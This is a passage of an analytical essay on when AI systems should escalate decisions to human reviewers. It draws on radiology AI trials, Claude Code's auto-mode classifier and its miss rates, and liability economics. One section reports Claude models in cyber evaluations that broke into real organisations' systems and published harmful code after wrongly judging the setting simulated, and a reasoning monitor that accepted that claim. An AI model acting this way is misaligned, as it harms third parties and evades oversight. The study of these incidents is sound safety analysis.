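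The usefulness of the later stages depends on how quickly an error does harm. If a doctor reviews Nolla's decisions daily, a patient given the wrong cream may have used it once or twice before the review. A next-day review is less useful to someone who has already taken a dangerous combination of pills. Reviewing only a sample of decisions is weaker still. If ten renewals in a month were seriously wrong, a random 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample about 35% of the time. Reviewers would probably find more errors by choosing cases that the AI nearly escalated, as these tend to carry the most risk.

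A system can earn a threshold only if someone has decided what counts as passing. IDx-DR had to beat targets that the researchers set before the trial. Doctronic's agreement lists what the company will measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. Another measure, the share of requests that the AI approves, rises when the AI becomes less cautious, so officials who treated a high approval rate as a success would reward too little escalation.

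Agreement with doctors is also a limited measure. Nolla has reported that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations, but readers can't tell from that figure whether the disagreements were over matters of taste or dangerous mistakes. Doctronic cites a study, co-written by its founders, in which its AI's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care consultations. Deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another 90 days is a different task. The IDx-DR trial was more demanding because it compared the software with independent specialists who had better images.

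The companies will also keep changing their systems. Doctronic promises in its proposal to feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training, which could improve it but would also mean that the version acting alone in the third stage is not the one doctors checked in the first. A rule like the FDA's change plans would help. The state could allow updates that pass a fixed test on old cases, and require a full review after larger changes or a serious error. Utah can modify or cancel the pilot at any time, but the agreement's stages only move toward less review by doctors, and nothing in them automatically restores a doctor's review before the AI acts if its performance gets worse.

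## Whether the system or a human is the better judge of safety

Utah's pilots treat a doctor's check as the safe arrangement and let the AI act alone only after a period of checking. That order makes sense if the doctor is the better judge. If the doctor misses more than the AI does, or approves nearly everything without looking, the check takes time without making patients safer. The comparison also matters in court, where a hospital looks careless if it relies on an unreliable safety judgement, or if it insists on human review after learning that its reviewers do worse than the AI.

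### AI that clears chest X-rays

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, a much-cited Danish study by Plesner, Müller and colleagues, tested a commercial tool on the X-rays of 1,529 patients from four hospitals. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* identifies the tool as Oxipit's ChestLink. Three chest radiologists decided what each X-ray showed, and the researchers then compared the AI with the reports hospital radiologists had written at the time. The AI identified 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, compared with 72.3% for the reports. For critical findings, the figures were 99.8% and 93.5%.

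This comparison favors the AI because it could leave any scan it was unsure about to people, while the radiologists had to give an answer on every scan. The AI cleared 130 scans and escalated the other 1,399. If it had picked the 130 at random, it would still have been credited with catching about 91% of the abnormal scans, because it escalated so many. It is fairer to count the abnormal scans among the 130 it cleared. There were ten, and random picking would have given about 94. The radiologists may also have left out old or trivial findings that the three experts counted.

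The number of misses attributed to humans depends heavily on what counts as a miss. The European Society of Radiology's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs* describes using AI to look for errors in 25,104 finished reports. Researchers confirmed clinically relevant misses in only 0.1% of cases. That figure is probably too low, since the method could not detect findings that both the radiologist and the AI had missed.

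In a later study of 1,961 patients, the Danish team removed the AI's advantage by setting its threshold so that it missed as many abnormal scans as the radiologists had, 158 each. The rate of critical misses was then 2.2% for the AI and 1.1% for the radiologists, according to HCPLive. At thresholds that caught at least 98% of abnormal scans, however, the AI had fewer critical misses than the radiologists' reports, according to RSNA. The AI was therefore a worse judge than the radiologists when both missed the same number of abnormal scans, but a safer one when it cleared only the scans it rated most likely to be normal.

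Two larger studies of ChestLink found few serious misses. *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 9,579 X-rays from primary care in Oulu, Finland. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a study in which ChestLink cleared 9,821 scans.

| Study | Scans the AI cleared | Radiologists or clinicians called abnormal | Judged important |
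|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | 130 | 10 (7.7%) | 1 (0.8%) |
| Keski-Filppula and colleagues | 1,701 | 156 (9.2%) | 9 (0.5%) |
| AuntMinnie | 9,821 | 426 (4.3%) | 15 (0.15%) |

The last column depends on who decides what is important. In Oulu, two radiologists reread the 156 disputed scans and dismissed 147 of the findings, such as healed rib fractures. The remaining nine were mild, and none was a tumour or a collapsed lung. But both radiologists co-wrote the study, which they carried out with Oxipit. The AI had cleared every disputed scan, so a lenient reading could only lower its miss count.

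*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of AI that sorts chest X-rays and concluded that such systems are ready for use. Only two of the 11 studies tested the AI on new scans as they came in, and one of those was the reviewers' own. Results varied widely. In an Indian study of about a million X-rays, the AI cleared 99.8% of them and, by the reviewers' calculation, missed a third of the abnormal ones. Because disease was so rare there, only 0.1% of the cleared scans were abnormal, so a hospital that looked only at that figure would think the system excellent.

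### The MASAI trial

Breast screening offers stronger evidence because a Swedish trial, MASAI, compared two complete ways of working. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI support. In the AI group, the system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, and only those scoring 10 went to two radiologists instead of one, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The AI also helped radiologists spot suspicious areas. About 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader, which cut the reading work by 44%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

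Most missed cancers are found later, so the researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
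| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The result passed narrowly, since it is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the difference as a 12% reduction, but that is about 11 women and could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the new method finds a larger share of cancers is stronger.

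MASAI supports replacing the second radiologist for most women, but not replacing both, because a radiologist read every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* suggests that the remaining radiologist could catch cancers the AI would miss. It scored old mammograms with an AI system and found that 7.3% of the cancers radiologists had detected scored below 10. An AI that cleared everything below 10 would have missed cancer in those 69 women. The AI system also scored 60% of the interval cancers below 10, though two radiologists had missed all of those as well.

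The scores also change with the software. When researchers compared an older and a newer version of a screening AI, the share of detected cancers scoring below 10 fell from 12.9% to 6.5%. Under MASAI's rule, an update like this would halve the number of such cancers whose scans only one radiologist reads, and a faulty update could double it, without anyone at the clinic changing the threshold.

### Claude Code's auto mode

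In software, the human reviewer is usually the programmer, who may see hundreds of requests a day. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier does most of that reviewing and returns it to the programmer only after repeated blocks. It checks each action against a list of things to block, then a list of exceptions, then what the user asked for. It judges actions by their effects, so it should treat a script that deletes a database as a deletion, whatever the script is called. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283.

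Anthropic reported at launch that the classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions and had a 0.4% false alarm rate. These figures don't settle whether it is a better judge than the programmer. With only 52 dangerous cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it, so they exclude any danger that both the employee and the check missed. We also can't tell from them how many of the 52 actions an ordinary user would have stopped. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

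### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August, Anthropic published an experiment on how carefully people do review. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, but the company recorded the answer. The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's totals give this breakdown:

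| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Using both judges, with a person checking the commands that auto mode allowed, would have raised the number of blocked commands in this experiment only from 937 to 943. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they seldom caught what it missed.

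The hired testers had little reason to care, because the code was not theirs and no customer depended on it, and they may have wanted to finish quickly. A programmer about to delete her own company's records would probably look harder, so the 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often real users catch a danger. Anthropic also sells the product that outperformed the testers. It did not report how many harmless requests the testers refused, and it used plainly dangerous commands, which favors a classifier that misjudges consent more often than danger. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous instructions and found that it missed most of the overreaching actions.

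The experiment is better evidence of how attention changes over a session. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. If testers didn't care about the project, that might explain a low rate throughout, but it doesn't so easily explain why the rate fell by two-thirds.

Records of real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Users approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone proves little, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if one command in 100 were dangerous. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which is stronger evidence. Plans come up less often and describe something users care about, so users seem to read them.

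Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The two groups of users may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm, so the difference may not be due to auto mode. But the figures undermine the assumption that sessions are safer when a human approves each step. Many users also wouldn't carefully review each step without auto mode, since a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the permission checks.

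### Automation complacency

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB described the habit of watching a machine less carefully the more reliable it is, which is called automation complacency. The testers' falling scores fit this pattern, but the testers were also getting tired, and the experiment cannot separate complacency from fatigue.

The problem is worse because missed disease is rare. Of the 3,000 scans the software cleared in the invented hospital, six show disease, or one in 500. A radiologist rereading them at 60 a day would come across one about every eight working days, and it would probably be faint, since the software had missed it. She couldn't tell from the work whether she was still paying attention.

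Automation bias, where a person follows the machine's wrong answer over their own judgement, is closely related to complacency. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* cites an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in which radiologists raised more false alarms when the AI gave them incorrect results. At a European radiology congress in March 2026, the radiologist Annemiek Snoeckx warned that trainees may learn to confirm the AI's answer and move on, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does AI toll the beginning of the end for chest x-ray reporting?*.

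Removing the easy cases also has drawbacks. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that radiologists who no longer see normal scans would find their remaining work more tiring and might lose their sense of what normal looks like. They suggest mixing some normal scans back into their work.

For these reasons, testing the AI or the radiologist alone can't show how well they will work together. MASAI avoided this problem by measuring them together. If the single readers read a mammogram less carefully because the AI had scored it as low risk, the results already include that effect.

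### Poor calibration and unfamiliar conditions

A system that is well calibrated on average can still be badly wrong about one group. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 scans that the invented hospital's software clears come from a new portable scanner, and those 300 include three of the six misses. The overall risk is still 0.2%, as the maker promised, but it is 1% for patients on the new scanner and 0.1% for everyone else. An audit that didn't separate patients by scanner would miss this difference.

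In July 2026, *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* reported results for one product at its factory setting in several hospitals in two countries. The product's performance differed between hospitals, and it detected obvious findings, such as fractures, better than subtle ones. Vasilev and colleagues found that the type of population, general or hospital, explained the differences in sensitivity between the studies they reviewed, but 11 studies is a small sample for such an analysis.

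A good record also doesn't carry over from one product to another by the same maker. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* tested ChestEye, which Oxipit makes to assist radiologists, on 1,470 patients. ChestEye caught only 29 of 116 enlarged hearts and seven of 14 cases of consolidation, where fluid or other matter fills part of the lung. These figures don't contradict ChestLink's results, because ChestLink does a different job at a far more cautious setting. But they show that a hospital using ChestEye to clear patients would risk missing these conditions.

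Some unfamiliar conditions are easy to specify in advance. ChestLink issues normal reports only for adults X-rayed from back to front while standing. Other conditions never appear in the image. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. A radiologist can learn this history from the referral, but software that processes only the image will report the same confidence for this patient as for a healthy one.

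### Models that took real systems for a simulation

Incidents at Anthropic in 2026 involved a more basic mistake about surroundings. While testing how well its Claude models could hack, the company gave each model a fictional target and told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The test machines were in fact online, and models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

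In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. Early on, the model wrote in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which was the actual year.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In this view, the models judged reasonably from false information, and whoever gave it to them was at fault. Anthropic changed its view in September after further experiments, and now thinks the models were biased towards conclusions that let them continue, and reckless in pursuing the task. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when researchers showed them the same evidence without the history of the task.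 When researchers edited the original record to make it clearer that the system was real, the model usually carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model stopped once it realised its target was real, but it continued the attack in most reruns. The tests were unusual because the models were told to break into something and lacked the safeguards of the public versions. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

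The incidents are a reason not to let the system doing a task be the only judge of whether to stop. Anthropic found that auto mode's separate classifier, which never sees the assistant's explanations, would have blocked two of the three incidents the company studied closely. Another Anthropic monitor, which does read a model's reasoning, accepted Mythos 5's claim that nothing was real. A human reviewer who knows only what an agent reports could make the same mistake.

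People didn't do well here either. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and for months neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed that the machines were online. The two affected organisations that Anthropic first reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic missed the fourth incident in its first search, which covered 141,006 test runs. No reviewer was approving the models' actions, so there was no reviewer to blame. Anthropic had trained the models, put them to work and given them the false description. It wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is nearly right, although Irregular contributed to the faulty set-up.

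### When an approval justifies blame

If 86% of professional testers approve a dangerous command, a particular programmer's approval of one is weak evidence that he was unusually careless. Courts can find a common habit careless, so the 86% figure would not automatically excuse him, but it would be a reason to look at whoever arranged the work so that most people fail. Blaming only him would make him what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having little control over it.

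The circumstances of a request matter more than whether someone approved it. A programmer who is told that the agent is about to delete the only copy of a customer's records has a fair chance to stop it if that is the day's only request, but a much worse chance if it is the sixtieth of the afternoon and the other 59 were harmless. The company that designed the requests can see both patterns in its data, as Tesla could see McGee's strikeouts. If its records show approvals arriving within a second of each request, it can't sensibly claim to have relied on those approvals.

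Reviewers remain responsible for choices they make before the approval requests begin. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on. A programmer who knows this and leaves auto mode on for such a change is responsible for ignoring that advice, even if approving each step would have been tiring.

Some doctors expect the law to be harsher. The Oxford radiologist Fergus Gleeson told the March congress that "if you act on an algorithm and something goes wrong, you will be responsible", according to AuntMinnieEurope. His warning makes sense only if a doctor saw the scan. Nash and colleagues note that the instructions for existing radiology software usually make the health professional responsible for every decision, and they find it hard to see how this rule could apply to AI that reports alone.

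### Requiring human review

Britain's medical radiation rules currently require a human to sign every X-ray report, so Nash and colleagues conclude that AI reporting without a human is illegal there. An English hospital that copied the invented hospital would be breaking those rules, which would probably help a patient who sued over a missed illness. The public may like the requirement, since in a survey the same paper cites, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported letting it act autonomously.

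The rule also harms some patients, who are harder to identify. About 330,000 X-rays in Britain have been waiting more than 30 days for a report. If software cleared some of the normal ones, radiologists could reach the others sooner, including some that show cancer. In the invented hospital, rereading the 3,000 cleared scans might find four of the six missed patients, which is 750 readings for each patient found. Whether that is the best use of the radiologists' time depends on what else they would be doing. A rule that a specialist must check every IDx-DR result would deprive some patients of the only eye examination they are likely to get.

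This evidence does not justify dropping human review wherever an AI has done well in a test. Most of the X-ray studies used old scans, the best trial kept a radiologist on every case, and auto mode still misses dangerous actions that a careful person would stop. The evidence is strongest against requiring a person to approve each of a long series of mostly harmless actions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act more sensibly requires effective oversight, which a signature on every report may not provide.

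If the harm is slow, a human can also review the system's decision after it has acted. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* describes a Singapore clinic that began using AI in January 2025. A primary care doctor there can act at once on an X-ray that the software labels normal, and a radiologist still reports it by the next day. The patient gets a quick answer, and a tumour that the software missed goes unnoticed for a day instead of months.

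An organisation that requires human review should find out whether its reviewers catch dangers. It could plant a few known dangers among the real cases, as Anthropic's experiment did, and count how many the reviewers stop. If they stop only one in 20, the organisation should redesign the reviewers' work before it blames one of them for missing a real danger.

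## Where the threshold for asking a human should lie

A reviewer who stops 1 in 20 dangers is worth consulting much less often than one who stops 16 in 20. The right threshold for asking a human therefore depends on the reviewer as well as the system, and on how serious the harm would be and how burdensome it is to ask. Engineers and judges have produced nearly identical rules for weighing these factors. Whether a company follows such a rule depends largely on how much of the harm it has to pay for.

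### Chow's rule

The engineer C. K. Chow published his rule for pattern-recognition machines that can either answer or "reject" a case, leaving it for someone else, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for yes-or-no questions. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection a penalty of 0.2. The machine should answer "yes" if the probability of yes is above 80%, answer "no" if it is below 20%, and reject everything in between. At a probability of 10%, answering "no" carries an average penalty of 0.1, which is less than the penalty for rejecting. At 30%, the average penalty is 0.3, so the machine should reject.

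Software that clears normal X-rays needs only the lower limit, because it never acts alone on a scan that it thinks is abnormal.

Chow's rule penalises every rejection equally, regardless of how well the person who receives the case can judge it. Research on "learning to defer" drops that assumption. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), Madras and colleagues introduced the problem by including the human expert's decisions in the loss that the system learns to minimise. Such a system is trained to pass on the cases that the expert is likely to judge better. Two cases with the same risk may then need different treatment. Claude Code's classifier most often errs about whether the user has consented to a command, which the user knows better than anyone. But the same user may be unable to help with an obscure command that few programmers understand.

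### The Hand formula

An American court made a similar comparison in a 1947 negligence case about whether a human needed to be present. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a pier in New York harbour. The bargee, who looked after it, had gone ashore the previous afternoon. Two men from a tug adjusted its mooring lines while moving other boats. Soon afterwards it broke loose with five other barges and drifted against a tanker. The tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge, which sank.

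In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a barge's owner sought compensation, and the court had to decide whether leaving the barge unattended was partly to blame. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge will break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if B is less than P times L. Hand thought it fair to require a bargee on board during daylight working hours in a crowded wartime harbour. But he wrote that a barge "must not be the bargee's prison", so he left open whether one had to be there at night.

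Hand also considered what the bargee could have done. The men from the tug would have ignored any protest about the ropes, so his absence did not cause the breakaway, and the barge's owner recovered in full for the collision damage. But if the bargee had been on board, he could have found the leak and called the tugs, whose pumps would have kept the barge afloat. The owner therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking. A precaution, including human review, counts only for the harm it would have prevented.

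### The formula for a threshold

Let p be the probability that acting alone on a case causes harm, and L the loss if it does. Let c be the loss from escalating the case, including the reviewer's time, any delay, and the loss when the reviewer wrongly blocks something harmless. Let h be the share of dangerous cases that the reviewer lets through.

1. If the system acts alone, the expected loss is pL.
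2. If it escalates, someone pays c, and the harm still happens if the reviewer misses the danger. The expected cost is c + phL.
3. Escalating is cheaper when p(1 − h)L is greater than c.
4. The threshold is therefore c / ((1 − h)L).

Suppose a wrong deletion by a software agent would cost $100,000, a review costs $20, and the reviewer catches 80% of dangers. The agent should ask when the probability that the deletion is wrong exceeds 20 / 80,000, or 1 in 4,000. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of dangers, as the hired testers did in Anthropic's experiment, the threshold rises to about 1 in 680. The agent should ask less often when review is weak because asking is less useful.

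This does not make a risk of 1 in 1,000 acceptable, because the expected loss at that level is $100 a case. The good reviewer removes $80 of it for $20, while the weak one removes only $13.60. A company with weak reviewers should look for another protection, such as a backup, or find out why its reviewers miss so much.

If the reviewer is perfect and the loss is 1, the formula gives Chow's lower limit. It is also close to Hand's comparison, with c as the burden and p(1 − h)L as the expected harm that the precaution would prevent.

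### What a company would choose

The formula minimises the total cost, whoever pays it, but a company has a financial reason to count only its own share. If the company bears a share a of the losses when the system acts alone, a share e of the losses when harm follows an escalated case, and a share k of the cost of escalation, then acting alone costs it apL and escalating costs it kc + ephL. It will therefore set its threshold at kc / ((a − eh)L).

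| Who pays | a | e | k | Good reviewer (catches 80%) | Weak reviewer (catches 13.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company pays for everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 680 |
| Blame passes to the reviewer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Blame passes, and the reviewer's time is free | 1 | 0 | 0 | Escalates everything | Escalates everything |
| The company pays a tenth of all losses | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 68 |
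| The company pays more for its reviewers' misses than for its software's | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | Never escalates | Never escalates |

A company that pays all the costs chooses the right threshold, so a regulator doesn't have to work it out. A company that paid half of each cost would also choose 1 in 4,000, because halving every cost doesn't change their ratio.

In the second row, the company escapes liability once a person has approved the action. With a good reviewer, the company escalates slightly too often. With a weak one, it still escalates risks of 1 in 5,000, where a $20 review prevents less than $3 of expected loss. Moving blame to the reviewer therefore distorts the threshold most when the reviewer is least able to prevent losses, the situation Elish calls a moral crumple zone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar description of current law, in which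 the supervisor who approves the last step is exposed to liability but the designer of the faulty component behind the error is not.

The company that makes a coding assistant is close to the third row, since it does not pay its customers' programmers. But it loses customers if it annoys them, so k is not quite zero. Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default suggests this pressure can be strong.

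Asking too often also raises h because reviewers' attention fades, which *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls approval fatigue. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices did this more often than those who did not. The researchers recruited mainly through LinkedIn and an online panel, so the exact share may not hold for developers in general. But a company can't assume that developers who review an agent's code carefully will also check its actions carefully before approving them.

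The fourth row shows the more obvious danger, under-escalation. A company may pay only a tenth of the losses because few injured people sue, or because its contracts cap what it owes. At a risk of 1 in 500, a $20 review would prevent $160 of expected loss but save the company only $16, so the system acts alone. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts a similar pattern across the economy, where unverified deployment becomes rational for individual firms under pressure to expand.

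Rules about the injured person's own fault can sharply reduce the share of damages a company pays. Nguyen and colleagues, whose mock jurors often moved blame from the AI to the victim, give the example of someone who is 1% at fault for an injury worth $100,000. Under comparative negligence, she recovers $99,000. Under contributory negligence, which a few US states still apply, she recovers nothing, and the company's share, *a*, falls from 0.99 to zero. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable, so that she could collect her full damages from whichever of them can pay.

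English hospitals could fall in the last row, since they may owe more for a radiologist's careless miss than for a miss by carefully chosen software. Suppose a hospital pays for a tenth of the losses from the software's misses and half of those from its radiologists' misses. If radiologists miss a fifth of the disease, escalating a scan removes a liability of 0.1pL and creates another of the same size. Review then doesn't reduce the hospital's liability, so the hospital has no financial reason to pay for it. This is a good reason to extend the hospital's non-delegable duty to software, because the duty would raise a to match e.

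### Liability and accuracy

Liability also affects how much a maker spends on improving the system's accuracy, which has been treated as fixed so far. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a doctor, who can pay to check an AI's advice before acting on it. If the expert is liable, she checks exactly as much as she should. But the maker then invests nothing in accuracy, because buyers cannot observe the investment and so will not pay more for it.

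If the maker is liable, it invests, though less than is ideal, and the expert no longer checks the right amount. She may check too little because someone else will pay for the harm. She may also check too much. If she worries about her reputation, she might take a risky step she would otherwise have avoided, because the maker would pay the compensation, and then check the advice to protect her name.

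De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the expert should be liable only if liability makes her check the AI and her checking is critical, and that the maker should be liable once the technology is accurate enough. The model is theoretical, with a single user and a single maker, but its main point also applies to thresholds. Making the hospital bear the whole loss might lead to the right amount of review but leave nobody with a reason to improve the product.

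### Companies that cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, because they can't pay more than they have. For a company in that position, a and e both fall to 0.3, and the threshold in the example rises from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 1,200.

Shavell found that this problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose a company with $45,000 faces a case with a 1 in 2,000 risk of harm, which it ought to escalate to the good reviewer. If it acts alone and harm follows, it loses all $45,000 under either rule.

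| Rule | Expected cost of acting alone | Expected cost of escalating |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $22.50 | $24.50 |
| Negligence | $22.50 | $20 |

Under strict liability, escalating costs the company $20 for the review plus $4.50 in expected liability because the reviewer might miss the danger, so the company acts alone. Under negligence, escalating counts as reasonable care and removes the liability, so the company escalates. But if the company had assets of $30,000, acting alone would cost it $15, less than the $20 review, and it would act alone under either rule.

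This ranking depends on whether care takes effort, as Shavell's model assumes, or money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs money, as reviewers do, strict liability produces more care than negligence. If an accident would take everything a company has left, the money it already spent on reviewers doesn't add to its total loss. This effect should be small for rare accidents, but it makes the case for negligence less clear than Shavell's result suggests.

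Even the largest AI companies could be unable to pay for a big enough disaster. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a developer worth less than a trillion dollars that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but one disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to prefer the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful.

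Strict liability also lets a court leave the choice of threshold to the company. Under negligence, the court has to decide what the threshold should have been, which means estimating p, L, c and h. Obidzinski and Oytana (2022) studied a person advised by an algorithm and found that a negligence rule generally gives the best outcome "when it can be used". Such a rule will be hard to use if the company never recorded its estimates.

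Strict liability also makes companies pay for the harm that remains even when the threshold is set correctly. Suppose an agent handles a million cases, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk of harm, and correctly escalates none of them. About 100 will end in harm, costing $10 million in total. Under negligence the company pays none of this, so it may use the agent for work that is not worth the damage. Ramakrishnan replies that courts can find it negligent to release a product whose remaining risk is unreasonable. That would cover an extremely dangerous agent, but probably not one that does only somewhat more harm than good.

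Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would decide case by case whether a business should pay without proof of fault. The decision would depend on what risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. Logue would not make businesses that offer AI financial advice pay for every loss, because a market crash hits all their clients at once and nobody can insure against it. But when an AI misses a disease, the error is mostly independent of other misses, and a hospital can spread the cost.

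Compulsory insurance is another way to deal with companies that cannot pay. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that it tends to make customers more careful when insurers can see how careful they are, and less careful when insurers can't. A numerical threshold is unusually easy to see, since an insurer could read it from the system's settings, check it against the logs and charge more for a looser one. Requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of money is cruder because it shuts out small firms that could have afforded the premiums.

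### Errors in the estimates

Chow's rule is optimal only if the system knows the exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Fumera and colleagues showed that a single threshold is no longer optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of case. A hospital could adapt this idea by setting a stricter threshold for scans from a portable machine if its software underestimates the risk for those scans.

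Adjusting the threshold to allow for an agent's errors works only if someone already knows which cases it gets wrong. Suppose an agent estimates a risk of 1 in 10,000 for each of 10,000 commands, but 100 of them use an unfamiliar tool and really carry a risk of 1 in 50. The expected total is about three harms, and about two of them come from those 100 commands. Moving the threshold will not separate these commands from the rest, because the agent gives them all the same score. The Claude models that mistook real companies' systems for a simulation made this kind of error.

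Low thresholds are also hard to test. To be reasonably confident that the risk is below 1 in 4,000, a company would need to see about 12,000 cases in a row without harm.

### Irreversible harm

L depends heavily on whether the action can be undone. If an agent deletes a folder that has a backup, restoring it might cost $50. At $20 a review, the threshold is then 1 in 2, so the agent should ask only if it is more likely than not to be wrong. Without the backup, the loss is $100,000 and the threshold is 1 in 4,000. Making the backup may cost far less than asking a person about thousands of deletions. Developers seem to agree. When Wu and colleagues asked them what would justify more autonomy, more than half of the answers were that agents should be bounded, observable or reversible.

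The formula is least reliable for rare catastrophes. For a possible loss of $1 billion, it gives a threshold of 1 in 40 million, and nobody can check an estimate that small by counting cases. It is safer to ask a human about any action that could cause such a loss, whatever risk the system estimates.

Human approval should be mandatory only for actions that are both hard to undo and seriously harmful if wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends approval for every irreversible action, including sending emails and making purchases. That is too broad, because an email confirming a lunch can't be unsent, but a mistake in it would do little harm.

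### Scarce reviewers

In the invented hospital, suppose a reading costs £10 and radiologists would find two-thirds of the disease in the scans that the software clears. The 2,000 scans added by the looser threshold have a 1.2% risk of disease, so they are worth reading if a missed disease costs more than £1,250. For the original 3,000, with an average risk of 0.2%, the figure is £7,500. Most people would put the harm of a missed serious disease well above both amounts, so on these numbers the hospital should not let the software clear any of these scans.

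But £10 is the right cost only if the hospital can hire more radiologists at that price. If it can't, reading a cleared scan makes another patient wait. Radiologists with a backlog should read the 7,000 escalated scans first, because those show serious disease 42 times as often as the cleared ones. Letting software clear 3,000 scans can therefore be right during a shortage, even if it would be wrong once the shortage ends.

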